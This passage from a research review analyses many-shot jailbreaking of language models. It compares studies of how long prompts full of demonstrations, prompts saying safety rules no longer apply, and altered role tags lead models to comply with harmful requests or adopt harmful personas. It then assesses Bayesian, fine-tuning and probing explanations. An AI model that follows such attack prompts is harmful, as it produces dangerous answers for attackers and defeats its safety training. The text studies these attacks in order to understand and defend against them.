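### Long prompts of safe examples

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that the attack gives a model a general tendency to respond rather than teaching it harmful patterns in particular, and that the length of the context matters more than its content. This seems incompatible with Dai and Patel's conclusion. Kim, Lee and colleagues filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful examples, safe examples, a mixture of the two, essays, or meaningless Latin-like text. They report that safe examples worked as well as harmful ones or better, especially on Llama models.

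The table gives their success rates on the larger Llama-3.1-70B, where the rate without any examples was about 3%. The "meaningless" examples are filler text in question-and-answer form.

| Type of example | 1 example | 8 | 64 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 47% | 4% | 1% | 4% | 85% |
| Half harmful, half safe | 32% | 29% | 2% | 2% | 68% |
| Safe | 83% | 90% | 33% | 0% | 33% |
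| Meaningless | 5% | 61% | 14% | 0% | 76% |

For every type of example, the success rate falls almost to zero at 256 examples and then jumps at 512, where the prompt reaches the model's maximum length. This differs from the usual picture of many-shot jailbreaking, in which success rises steadily with the number of demonstrations. The very high rates for safe examples come from short prompts of about 2,000 tokens or less. At the maximum length, harmful examples succeeded much more often than safe ones, which contradicts the statement by Kim and colleagues that safe examples were more effective on Llama models at all lengths.

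Length alone does not explain the results either. At 128,000 tokens, continuous filler text had a 95% success rate on this model, while essays of the same total length had a 15% success rate, so the content evidently matters, even if its harmfulness does not decide the outcome.

All the prompts in the table also began with a malicious instruction telling the model that its safety rules no longer applied. Kim and colleagues used this instruction whenever they compared safe and harmful examples, and they report results with a neutral instruction only for harmful examples. Those results are lower for most prompt lengths, and Llama-3.1-8B gave no harmful answers, however many examples the prompt contained.

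On the 70B model, the malicious instruction alone had a 3% success rate. Adding a single safe example after it raised the rate to 83%, and essays raised it to 91% at around 8,000 tokens. The essays don't show an assistant complying with anything, so at least part of the effect must come from something other than learning compliance from examples. The extra text may make the instruction look less like an attack, or it may weaken the model's resistance to it.

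### Whether the two studies conflict

The designs differ in almost every respect:

| | Dai and Patel | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.1 (8B and 70B), Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 72B) |
| Target requests | 1,404, including some that the models answer anyway | 50 that models refused in a preliminary test |
| Malicious instruction | No | Yes, in every test with safe examples |
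| Maximum number of examples | 128 | 512 in the main comparison |
| Length of each example | Up to 2,000 characters, or about 500 tokens | About 250 tokens on average |
| Form | Earlier turns of the conversation | Text labelled "User:" and "Assistant:" |
| Judge | WildGuard, which detects refusals | GPT-4o, which labels replies safe or unsafe |

The judges probably contribute little to the disagreement, because GPT-4o was also instructed to consider whether the model accepted or rejected the request. Example length is also unlikely to explain why one kind of example did better than the other, because the harmful and safe examples were similar in length in both studies.

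The target requests matter more, because they determine how far compliance can fall. Llama-3.1-8B complied with a third of Dai and Patel's requests before it had seen any demonstrations, so harmless demonstrations could reduce compliance considerably. On the 50 requests that Kim and colleagues selected, the same model started at 2%, so dilution could hardly have lowered the rate further.

Llama-3.1-8B is the only model that appears in both studies, and its results are much less dramatic than the 70B model's. With the malicious instruction and a varied set of safe examples, the attack's success rate peaked at 22% (11 harmful answers to 50 requests) with 8 examples and fell to zero by 128. With a single safe example repeated instead, the rate reached about 36% and was still 12% with 128 copies.

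The two studies therefore test different things. Dai and Patel show that harmless demonstrations alone do not produce compliance with harmful requests, at least in the finished versions of the models they tested. Kim and colleagues show that many kinds of text, including safe examples, can help a malicious instruction succeed. A direct test would be to give Llama-3.1-70B safe examples without the malicious instruction. If the success rate stayed near zero, the apparent conflict would disappear.

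Findings still conflict on how harmful demonstrations affect Llama-3.1-8B. Kim and colleagues found no effect under the neutral instruction, but Dai and Patel found a clear rise in compliance, and Chen and colleagues recorded a success rate of 63.5%. The selection of clear-cut requests may explain part of the gap. The source of the demonstrations may also matter, since Kim and colleagues took most of theirs from public datasets, which Llama's developers could have used in safety training.

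Kim and colleagues also found that, on Llama-3.1-8B, the negative log-likelihood of a prepared harmful reply fell steadily as harmful examples accumulated, while the success rate stayed close to zero at most of the lengths tested. The model may have been learning how such replies are worded without starting to give them, much as Llama copied the demonstrations' opening words even when it refused.

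### Changing the topic

A new employee who sees colleagues ignore the dress code every day learns little about whether they ignore the fire regulations. If the same colleagues also ignore the parking rules, the expenses policy and the sign-in sheet, the employee may well conclude that nobody there follows any rules.

Anil and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude 2.0. They tested the attack on requests about deception. It failed when all the demonstrations concerned discrimination, but when they drew demonstrations from every category except deception, it worked about as well as it did with demonstrations about deception.

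The varied demonstrations worked even though none of them dealt with deception, which rules out a lesson tied to one subject. The narrow ones failed, which counts against a general rule of complying with harmful requests, since a model could have learned that rule from any category. The model seems to generalise about as far as the range of demonstrations suggests. Even the varied set transferred imperfectly. When Anil and colleagues repeated the test for all four categories, each time leaving out demonstrations from the target category, the attack was weaker in most categories but still became more effective as demonstrations were added.

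The narrow test has a weakness, however, because discrimination may be an unusual category. In the sample answers that Anil and colleagues print, the discrimination answer is an argument in prose, while the answers from other categories are numbered instructions. A model shown only arguments might be less likely to write instructions, whatever it had learned about harm.

Results from Kim and colleagues support the same conclusion. They compared six sets of demonstrations, each on a single topic, with a mixed set and found no consistent advantage for the mixed set. With the longest prompts, demonstrations about crime succeeded on 100% of requests to Llama-3.1-70B and those about cybersecurity on 98%, compared with 85% for the mixed set. Demonstrations about discrimination did worst, both on this model (43%) and on Qwen2.5-14B. Demonstrations on a single topic can therefore work, though those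 about discrimination seem to transfer poorly. These prompts again included the malicious instruction, which may have helped the models generalize beyond a single topic.

More varied demonstrations also appear to make attacks more effective on other models. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* reports that the success rate of text attacks with eight demonstrations rose from 26% to 42% on GPT-5.4, and from 28% to 44% on Gemini-3.5, as the number of harm categories grew from one to eight. However, using more categories also makes it more likely that one of them matches the target request. Anil and colleagues avoided this problem in the experiment that left out the target's category. In their HarmBench replication, demonstrations from the target's own category did increase success somewhat, mainly when there were few demonstrations.

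### Changing the role tags

The demonstrations also indicate who is speaking. If the model continues the text as the assistant shown in the prompt, it must first identify which speaker is the assistant. The tags normally show this, so Anil and colleagues altered them in three ways: swapping the user and assistant tags, translating them into another language, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer".

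None of these changes stopped the attack. They shifted the starting point of the power law but left its slope almost unchanged, so the model learned from additional demonstrations at about the same rate. The altered prompts appeared to work slightly better than the originals, possibly because safety training had used only the standard tags. Newer models may be more sensitive to layout, as GPT-5.4 was in Polyakov and Kuznetsov's tests.

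Anil and colleagues then calculated the average difference between the model's internal activations at the user tag and at the assistant tag across 1,000 ordinary conversations. This gave them a direction running from "user" to "assistant". In other conversations, they replaced the tags with unrelated words, such as the names of two fruits, and measured how closely the activations at those words aligned with the direction. Over the first few exchanges, the activations at the word for the assistant moved towards the assistant end, and those at the word for the user moved towards the user end. This happened even when the conversation opened with a message from the assistant, which initially made the model reverse the roles.

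The model can thus infer from the content who the assistant is. Any explanation based on character requires this ability, because a model that relied entirely on the official tags could not adopt the role of an unlabelled speaker. The finding does not show that the model adopts the role during an attack. The analysis used ordinary conversations, and Anil and colleagues did not test whether disrupting the direction would change the model's behaviour.

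### Telling harmful and harmless demonstrations apart

Llama, OLMo and Gemma respond differently to harmful and harmless demonstrations, so something in these models must distinguish the two. They may still recognise harm while under attack, but the difference in responses alone doesn't establish this.

The distinction rests on more than topic or style. Dai and Patel repeated their first test with two other sets of harmless demonstrations. One consisted of the harmful requests rewritten to be innocent, with the same sentence structure. The other came from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests on sensitive subjects that models often refuse by mistake. Compliance in the three susceptible models again rose with the share of harmful demonstrations. Dai and Patel conclude that the models respond to the harmfulness of the demonstrated request. However, only the harmful demonstrations contain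 harmful answers, so the models may be reacting to the answers.

A model could also separate the two kinds of demonstration without representing harm, by tracking only whether it would normally refuse the request. A demonstration in which the assistant helps may have more influence when the model would have predicted a refusal, because it is more surprising. This would require a working refusal signal, which Zhao and colleagues showed is different from a harmfulness signal. The OR-Bench requests provide a partial check, because they are harmless but often refused. For Llama, in prompts of up to 32 demonstrations, the harmful demonstrations contrasted less with these requests than with ordinary ones, so expected refusals may play some part.

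The larger gap in the argument is that it doesn't establish how the models judge the target request. Dai and Patel's results show that the models can tell harmful material from harmless material somewhere in the prompt. A language model's hidden states at any word depend only on the text up to that word, so its hidden states for the first demonstration are the same whether two or two hundred others follow. A model could therefore recognise the harm in the early demonstrations, change its behaviour because of them, and no longer recognise harm by the time it reaches the target request. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to measure the model's hidden states or its stated judgement at the target request.

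### Tasks without a harmful request

The insult test contains no harmful requests for Claude 2.0 to misjudge. Anil and colleagues used 568 innocent questions that people had written while helping to train an assistant, such as whether the model knows anything about Cantonese opera. The personality questions are also harmless, since they ask the model whether it agrees with a statement about itself. Claude 2.0 still adopted the demonstrated behaviour in both tests.

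Demonstrations can therefore produce bad behaviour without any loss of harm recognition, at least in the sense of noticing that a request is harmful. Such a loss cannot fully explain the effect of many-shot prompts.

The argument counts equally against an explanation based only on refusal. A well-behaved model answers questions about opera politely, and the demonstrations make it answer rudely. On the personality questions, it normally denies having psychopathic traits. The model's behaviour changed in both tests, although neither of its normal answers was a refusal. A simpler explanation is that the model imitates the assistant in the prompt, whether it adopts that assistant's whole character or only its way of answering.

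A defender of the lost-recognition account could argue that a model normally recognises the harm in its own insulting answer and that the demonstrations suppress this recognition. The insult test does not rule that out, but the argument is about how the model judges its reply, not how it judges the request.

Claude 2.0 needed far fewer demonstrations to start insulting users than to start answering malicious requests. This may be because safety training adds an extra obstacle to answering harmful requests, but the tasks also differ in other ways. A model can insult someone in a few words, while explaining how to commit a crime takes a long and detailed answer. If the extra obstacle exists, the insult test cannot show whether the demonstrations overcome it by weakening the model's recognition of harm or its tendency to refuse.

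## Why more demonstrations have more effect

Researchers have offered two main explanations for the power law by which the attack strengthens as demonstrations accumulate. In the belief account, each demonstration is evidence about which kind of assistant is speaking, and the model's belief shifts towards an assistant that helps with anything. In the fine-tuning account, reading the demonstrations temporarily alters the model's computations, much as a short round of training on them would. Simple models of attention, the operation by which a language model draws on earlier tokens, also produce power laws, without involving beliefs or training.

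### Working out what kind of text this is

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from many kinds of documents, and it predicts better if it can identify which kind it is processing. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) argues that in-context learning is a by-product of this skill. In the paper's example, a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". The model recognizes the pattern of a name followed by a nationality, which is common in biographies, and continues with "Polish", a fact it already knew about Curie.

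Xie and colleagues use the word "concept" for whatever the parts of a document have in common. The model's prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by how strongly it believes in each:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

Under Bayes' rule, n examples change the weight of a rival concept relative to the right one by a factor of about exp(n·r), where r measures how much better or worse the rival predicts an average example. If the rival predicts worse, r is negative and the rival's relative weight shrinks exponentially with n. Xie and colleagues proved that with unlimited examples the model's predictions become as accurate as possible, if the right concept differs enough from its rivals.

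The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly and that a hidden Markov model, a simple random process, generates every document. Real text is far more complicated. Xie and colleagues also trained small models on artificial text generated by hidden Markov models, and these became more accurate with more examples and with longer ones.

### Adding up the evidence

In many-shot jailbreaking, the concept would be the character of the assistant. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* reduces the problem to two hypotheses. Under c, the speaker has the character that the demonstrations show, and under c′ it does not. For a prompt x, Bayes' rule gives

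log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The log posterior odds equal the log prior odds plus the log likelihood ratio. The prior odds are the model's odds before any demonstrations, and the likelihood ratio compares how well the two hypotheses predict the demonstrations. Log odds of zero mean a probability of 50%.

If every demonstration counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to their number, N. Measured log-probabilities change more slowly than that, so the researchers built in a discount. They multiplied the evidence by N^(−α), which leaves a total proportional to N · N^(−α) = N^(1−α). With α = 0.5 the total grows as √N, and it takes four times as many demonstrations to double the evidence. The formula becomes

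log posterior odds = b + γ·N^(1−α)

where b is the log prior odds and γ sets the strength of the evidence.

The probability of c is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), which traces an S-shaped curve. At log-odds of −6, one more unit of evidence raises the probability from 0.25% to 0.7%, a change too small to detect in most experiments. At zero, the same unit raises it from 50% to 73%. At +6, the probability is already 99.75% and can barely rise further. As evidence builds up steadily, a model can therefore appear safe for a long stretch and then change its behaviour fairly suddenly.

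In an invented example, N demonstrations add 0.75·√N to the log odds of the demonstrated character. One model starts with prior log odds of −6 for that character, or about 1 to 400, and another starts with −12, or about 1 to 163,000.

| Demonstrations | Evidence | Log-odds from −6 | Probability | Log-odds from −12 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.25% | −12 | 0.0006% |
| 16 | 3 | −3 | 4.7% | −9 | 0.01% |
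| 36 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 18% | −7.5 | 0.06% |
| 64 | 6 | **0** | 50% | −6 | 0.25% |
| 100 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 82% | −4.5 | 1.1% |
| 256 | 12 | 6 | 99.8% | **0** | 50% |

The log-odds cross zero at 64 demonstrations for one model and at 256 for the other, so doubling the starting distance from zero quadruples the number of demonstrations needed. In general, they cross zero at N\* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)). The second model would appear almost perfectly safe in a test with 64 demonstrations.

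As long as α is below 1, the evidence grows without limit and eventually outweighs any prior that is not completely certain. Similarly, Anil and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour a language model is capable of, if the model performs Bayesian inference over its context.

The discount is the weakest part of the argument. Bayes' rule explains why evidence accumulates, but the researchers took the slowdown from the measured power law, so the formula cannot also explain it. If a Bayesian learner treated the demonstrations as independent, the evidence would accumulate without slowing down.

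The S-shaped curve also differs from a power law in long prompts. A power law without a floor divides the negative log-likelihood by the same factor each time the number of demonstrations quadruples. In the invented example, the first model's negative log-likelihood for an answer in character is 0.69 at 64 demonstrations and 0.0025 at 256, about 280 times lower. At 1,024 it would be more than 160,000 times lower than at 256. Over a limited range, both formulas can fit the same measurements.

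### The tests on five personas

The researchers tested their formula on yes-or-no questions about five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, the model had to say whether it would make each of 1,000 statements. Half of the in-character answers were "yes" and half "no", so a model could not succeed by always agreeing. Most of the work used Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 demonstrations.

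They combined the demonstrations with a steering vector, which pushes a model towards a behaviour from the inside. To make one, they averaged the model's hidden states over answers that fit a persona, did the same for answers that did not, and subtracted the second average from the first. They then added the resulting vector, multiplied by a strength m, to the hidden states at one layer while the model was running. If the model represents the persona along a direction, this should add a constant to the log-odds:

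log posterior odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Steering then has the same effect as a different prior, and the S-shaped curve should shift along the demonstration axis. In the invented example, a vector that adds 1.5 to the log-odds would move the first model's crossing from 64 demonstrations to 36, and one that subtracts 1.5 would move it to 100.

The measured curves were S-shaped and shifted in this way. The researchers fitted the four constants a, b, γ and α to part of the data, then predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit. The predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98, averaged over the five personas, and predicted crossing points correlated with observed ones at 0.97. Correlations were about as high for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. The 70B model adopted the personas after only a few demonstrations, consistent with Anil and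 colleagues' finding that larger models learn faster.

A correlation this high shows that the formula describes the data well, but it is weaker evidence that the model holds a belief. The researchers tried 33 steering strengths, many of them close together, so most predictions were for strengths between those already used to fit the formula. Another smooth S-shaped formula might have done as well. The formula also describes averages over many prompts and allows only two hypotheses. Very strong steering broke the pattern and pushed the answers towards chance, even after many demonstrations.

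### Bayesian curves for harmful requests

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) ran a similar study that included harmful requests, using many-shot prompts built from HarmBench. They tested seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters on these prompts, as well as on three sets of personality questions and two reasoning benchmarks. Their formula also starts from Bayes' rule, but its log-odds grow in direct proportion to the number of demonstrations.

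The Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.163, relative to the average measured probability. A logistic curve with no Bayesian interpretation did slightly better, at 0.160, and an ordinary power law did slightly worse, at 0.168. Arora and colleagues therefore do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. Their formula had a clearer advantage in small models trained on artificial data. When it was fitted to the first 5% of each curve, it predicted the rest with an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law.

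Arora and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The tuned model had a lower fitted prior for harmful behaviour, but with enough demonstrations its belief in that behaviour still approached the maximum. In the terms of the worked example, training moved b from −6 towards −12 and changed little about how evidence accumulates. This is consistent with Anil and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly raises C and hardly changes α. However, the fitted number is literally a prior only if the model really does weigh hypotheses.

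### A safe mode and a harmful mode

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* applies the same reasoning to models that accept images as well as text. It treats a model as a mixture of a safe mode and a harmful mode, either of which may produce a harmful answer, though the harmful mode does so more often:

P(harmful answer) = p_s + (p_h − p_s) · P(harmful mode | prompt)

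Here p_s and p_h are the chances of a harmful answer in the safe and harmful modes. Safety training lowers the prior probability of the harmful mode, but not to zero. Each harmful demonstration adds to the log-odds of that mode, and each benign one subtracts from them.

With text demonstrations alone, the success rate for GPT-5.4 was 10.8% with no harmful demonstrations, 29.2% with four, 35.7% with eight and 46.9% with twelve. The rate for Gemini-3.5 rose from 19.3% to 50.5% over the same range. The researchers say this confirms their theory, but almost any explanation of the attack predicts that more demonstrations will have more effect.

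The size of the steps is more informative, because in the simplest version of the theory every harmful demonstration adds the same amount of evidence. Converted to log-odds, the rates for GPT-5.4 are about −2.1, −0.9, −0.6 and −0.1 at 0, 4, 8 and 12 demonstrations. The first four demonstrations added 1.2, the next four 0.3 and the last four 0.5. This conversion assumes that the harmful mode always gives a harmful answer and the safe mode never does. If that is roughly right, the early demonstrations added more evidence than the later ones, as the discount in the persona study implies.

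The researchers suggest one reason for such a slowdown: similar demonstrations partly repeat each other. Their formula subtracts a penalty for every pair of similar harmful demonstrations. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of demonstrations, so if the average penalty stayed constant, it would eventually outweigh the evidence and long attacks would fail. Repetition is a plausible explanation, but the formula cannot hold for hundreds of demonstrations.

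They also looked for the two modes inside Qwen3-VL-8B by collecting hidden states from its responses to different prompts. Two clusters described these states better than one, three or four. But refusals and compliant answers contain very different words, which alone could produce two clusters, so the result does not show that the model chooses a mode before it answers.

### Reading as a form of training

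Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the training answers more likely. For each answer, the developer computes a loss, which is the answer's negative log-likelihood, and then the gradient of the loss, which is the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest. Moving the weights a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. An attacker with access to the weights could fine-tune a model on harmful answers and weaken its refusals. Chen and colleagues argue that a many-shot prompt has much the same effect during a single reading, with no lasting change to the weights.

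Their argument begins by treating the prompt as a temporary change of weights. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W. Without the demonstrations the input is a vector a, and with them it is a + Δa. In simplified form,

W(a + Δa) = (W + ΔW)a, where ΔW = (WΔa)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

The original layer with the demonstrations gives the same output as a layer with altered weights without them. Chen and colleagues apply this equivalence token by token, following earlier theoretical work. The equivalence is exact, but it holds for any prompt, including harmless ones, so it is not evidence that harmful demonstrations change the weights in a harmful direction. The weight change ΔW also depends on a, and therefore on the request, whereas ordinary fine-tuning makes one change that applies to every request.

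The rest of the argument supplies the direction. Let Z(x; θ) be the model's activations for the target request x, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on demonstration i. Chen and colleagues write the activations under attack as those of a model that has taken one gradient step of size η:

Z\*(x) = Z(x; θ − (η/N)·Σ gᵢ)

For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with its tangent, gives

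Z\*(x) ≈ Z(x; θ) − (η/N)·Σ J(x)gᵢ

J(x) describes how the activations respond to small changes in each weight. Each demonstration pushes the activations slightly in the direction that fine-tuning on it would, and the total shift is the average of these pushes multiplied by η.

The expansion requires smooth activations and a step small enough that the leftover terms, which grow with the square of the step, are negligible. A successful attack turns a firm refusal into compliance, and the shift needed to do that may be too large for a linear approximation.

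Chen and colleagues say they prove that processing the demonstrations is "functionally equivalent to gradient-based fine-tuning on harmful data". Elsewhere they say more cautiously that it resembles fine-tuning under a first-order approximation, which is closer to what the mathematics supports. In the equation for Z\*(x), they assume that the demonstrations act as a gradient step, and they use the expansion only to work out what such a step would do. To establish the equivalence, one would have to fine-tune a model on the demonstrations and find that its activations match those of the original model when given them in its prompt.

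The formula also averages the push over demonstrations. If each demonstration pushes the activations by about the same amount in the same direction, that average is as large for 4 demonstrations as for 256, so the formula as written predicts no growth with length unless η also increases. Chen and colleagues' equation for ordinary fine-tuning uses a sum, which would grow, but the small-step assumption then becomes harder to defend as the prompt gets longer.

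Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, examined earlier claims that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent. Some of those claims came from models trained to learn from examples, and others from weights that researchers had constructed by hand. One construction required more than 99.99% of the entries in certain matrices to be zero, but the matrices in LLaMA-7B were far less sparse. In-context learning and real fine-tuning also changed LLaMA-7B's output probabilities differently. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis. None of their comparisons involved safety training or jailbreaks, so a looser resemblance remains possible.

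### Power laws from averaging

Anil and colleagues' own explanation involves induction heads. An attention head is a component that gathers information from earlier tokens. An induction head is an attention head that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and copies what came next. In a sequence such as "a a a a", it predicts another "a".

Their simplified model extends this idea to whole demonstrations. The early layers condense each demonstration into one vector, a single head averages the n vectors, and the later layers use that average to answer the target request. The average is noisy when n is small and approaches a fixed value as n grows, with a typical error that shrinks as 1/√n. Averaging over many prompts cancels errors in opposite directions but leaves an effect proportional to the square of the error. The gap between the chance of success and its limit therefore shrinks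 as 1/n, a power law with an exponent of 1.

The same exponent arises if the head pays some attention to the marker at the start of the text. As the number of demonstrations n grows, the marker's share of attention falls roughly as 1/n, so the marker has less influence on the result.

Anil and colleagues did not test whether real models work this way. The calculation gives an exponent of 1 for every model, but they measured larger exponents in larger models. The noise mechanism alone does not determine whether success rises or falls with n, because that depends on how the later layers respond to errors in the average.

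### Order, mixtures and a single refusal

All these explanations predict that more harmful demonstrations will usually make the attack stronger. Their predictions differ more when the demonstrations are rearranged, mixed with harmless ones or contradicted by a refusal.

| Explanation | Order of demonstrations | Adding harmless demonstrations | Adding one refusal to a long attack |
|---|---|---|---|
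| Belief about one fixed character | No effect | Depends on whether the rival characters would answer them differently | Can outweigh many demonstrations from any position |
| One averaged training step | No effect | Weakens the attack by lowering the average | Small effect unless its gradient is unusually large |
| One training step per demonstration | Can matter | Little effect if the model already gives such answers | Can depend on its position |
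| Averaging by an attention head | No effect | Weakens the attack by changing the average | Small effect, shrinking as 1/n |

Dai and Patel found that harmful demonstrations work best when they come last, which contradicts every row that predicts no effect of order. Xie and colleagues had already found that order mattered in their small models. In the multimodal study, the researchers spread the same demonstrations over several turns of dialogue, found the same upward trend and inferred that placement does not matter. But they did not rearrange the demonstrations, so their experiment does not test Dai and Patel's finding.

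Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, raised a broader objection. A Bayesian learner must ignore the order of the examples if that order carries no information. Its average prediction should also stay the same when it generates further examples and adds them to the prompt, because it has received no new information. Falck and colleagues tested this second requirement on artificial data with models that included Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The predictions stayed stable over short sequences but drifted over longer ones, and the researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

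A defender of the belief account can drop the assumption that the character stays fixed. A learner that allows the character to change is still Bayesian, and it gives recent behaviour more weight. Neither the persona formula nor the formula from Arora and colleagues allows for such change.

Mixing harmless demonstrations with harmful ones is a poor test of the belief account, because the account is consistent with most results. If a safe assistant and a harmful one would answer a cooking question equally well, the exchange isn't evidence for either character, which fits Dai and Patel's result for OLMo. If harmless conversations are more typical of a safe assistant, they are evidence against the harmful character, which fits the results for Llama and Gemma. To make a prediction, researchers would have to measure, before running the attack, how likely each character is to produce the harmless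 conversations.

In the belief account, one refusal can outweigh many demonstrations. Suppose that a normal assistant refuses a request 99% of the time and the demonstrated character refuses it 0.1% of the time. A single refusal then lowers the log-odds of that character by log(0.99/0.001), or about 6.9, while the 64 demonstrations in the worked example raise them by only 6. However, Chen and colleagues found that one refusal example barely weakened the attack on Llama-3.1-8B when it was at the start of the prompt but nearly stopped it when it was at the end. This conflicts with the belief account if the character is fixed, because the refusal's position should then make no difference.

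Chen and colleagues attribute this to an opposing training step that pulls the activations at the target request back towards refusal. However, they placed the successful example after the request, and later text cannot change the activations at the request. The example must have changed the activations at later tokens, where the model prepares its reply.

### Beliefs about the speaker and judgements about the request

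The belief account describes what the model expects the assistant to do, not whether the model recognises the request as harmful. Suppose two characters answer every request, but one knows when a request is dangerous and the other sees no danger. If both would give the demonstrated answers with the same probability, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so no number of demonstrations can favour one over the other. A model that initially assigns the knowing character three times the probability of the oblivious one will keep that ratio after 256 demonstrations, even though it has become almost certain that the assistant is one of the two.

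Demonstrations could distinguish the two characters if the answers contained a clue, such as a remark that the activity is dangerous. Without such a clue, which character the model adopts depends on its prior. The formulas in these studies treat both characters as one, so they can fit the data well whether the model still recognizes harm or no longer does.

The fine-tuning account also leaves open whether demonstrations erode harm recognition or only refusal. The loss measures only how probable the words of the harmful answer are. A training step could make those words more probable by weakening the refusal signal, by weakening the recognition of harm that triggers it, or by strengthening the tendency to answer in the demonstrated form. Chen and colleagues also report that hidden states drift towards those of harmless requests, but this is a separate measurement that does not follow from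 the expansion. The equation has a single term for the total shift in the activations, which does not separate the part related to harm from the part related to refusal.

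## How harm recognition is measured apart from refusal

To find out whether an attack weakens harm recognition or only refusal, researchers have to measure the two separately. They mostly do this by looking for directions in a model's hidden states. Most of the evidence so far comes from plain requests and short jailbreaks.

### Finding a direction and testing it

Researchers usually obtain a direction in the same way as the steering vectors in the persona study, by subtracting one average from another. For harmfulness, they average the hidden state h at one layer and token over two sets of prompts:

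v = (average h over harmful prompts) − (average h over harmless prompts)

Researchers then scale v to length 1. *HARC*, for instance, used 300 harmful requests from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations.

In an invented example, each hidden state has two numbers. The harmful prompts average (5, 2) and the harmless ones (1, 2), so the difference is (4, 0), and scaled to length 1 it gives the direction (1, 0). Only the first number varies with harm. A new prompt with the hidden state (4, 7) has a reading of 4 along this direction, closer to the harmful average of 5 than to the harmless average of 1. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and a direction usually mixes many of them.

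Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

A difference between averages is only a correlation. To test whether the model uses the direction, researchers add it to the hidden states with some strength α, or remove it:

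adding: h′ = h + α·v

removing: h′ = h − (h·v)v

Here h·v is the reading along v, so removal sets this reading to zero and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. In the example, (4, 7) becomes (0, 7).

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to comply once the researchers removed one direction from their activations at every layer and token. Adding the same direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

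Such changes can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the concept. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, subtracting a random vector stopped between 29% and 43% of jailbreaks that had previously worked, in some cases because the answers broke off or no longer made sense. A convincing test therefore compares the direction with a random one of the same length. A probe that has not passed such a test is weaker evidence. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded harmful requests, the researchers tried to use a probe to tell lost recognition from lost refusal. They withdrew that attempt because they had shown only that the probe's readings correlated with the concept.

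A safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so the difference between the averages for the two kinds of request could reflect the harm in the request, the coming refusal, or both. To separate them, researchers need cases where the model makes a mistake, either by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one.

### Two positions in the prompt

Chat templates add a few closing tokens after the user's text to mark the end of the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues found that models refused far fewer harmful requests when these tokens were left out, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens. They therefore compared the last instruction token, where the user's text ends, with the last prompt token, where the closing tokens end. The model has processed the whole request by either position, so missing information cannot explain a difference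 between them.

The researchers located two clusters of hidden states at each position, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which cluster was closer to the hidden states for the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it accepted and harmless requests it refused. None of these requests used a jailbreak.

| The model's mistake | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last prompt token |
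|---|---|---|
| Accepts a harmful request | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Refuses a harmless request | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

At the last instruction token, the hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful, while at the last prompt token they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring positions. In Llama 2, these were all the closing tokens and the three tokens before them. The last instruction token was the only position where harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused both grouped by their true harmfulness in every model.

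Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the grouping at the last prompt token. The model might represent harmfulness there as well, but accept some harmful requests because it misclassifies them as harmless. Clusters alone cannot rule this out, so the researchers then used steering.

### The reply inversion task

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the model's activations on a harmless request makes the model refuse it, so a refusal doesn't show which concept has changed. The reply inversion task separates the two by requiring opposite words for recognizing harm and refusing. After the request, the researchers ask whether it could cause harm and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not.

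When asked whether a request for a cake recipe is harmful, the model normally answers "No". Zhao and colleagues found that adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The result for the harmfulness direction is the more convincing of the two. Adding the direction to a plain request makes the model refuse, while adding it to the inversion question makes the model output "Certainly". A vector that only made certain words more likely would be very unlikely to have both effects.

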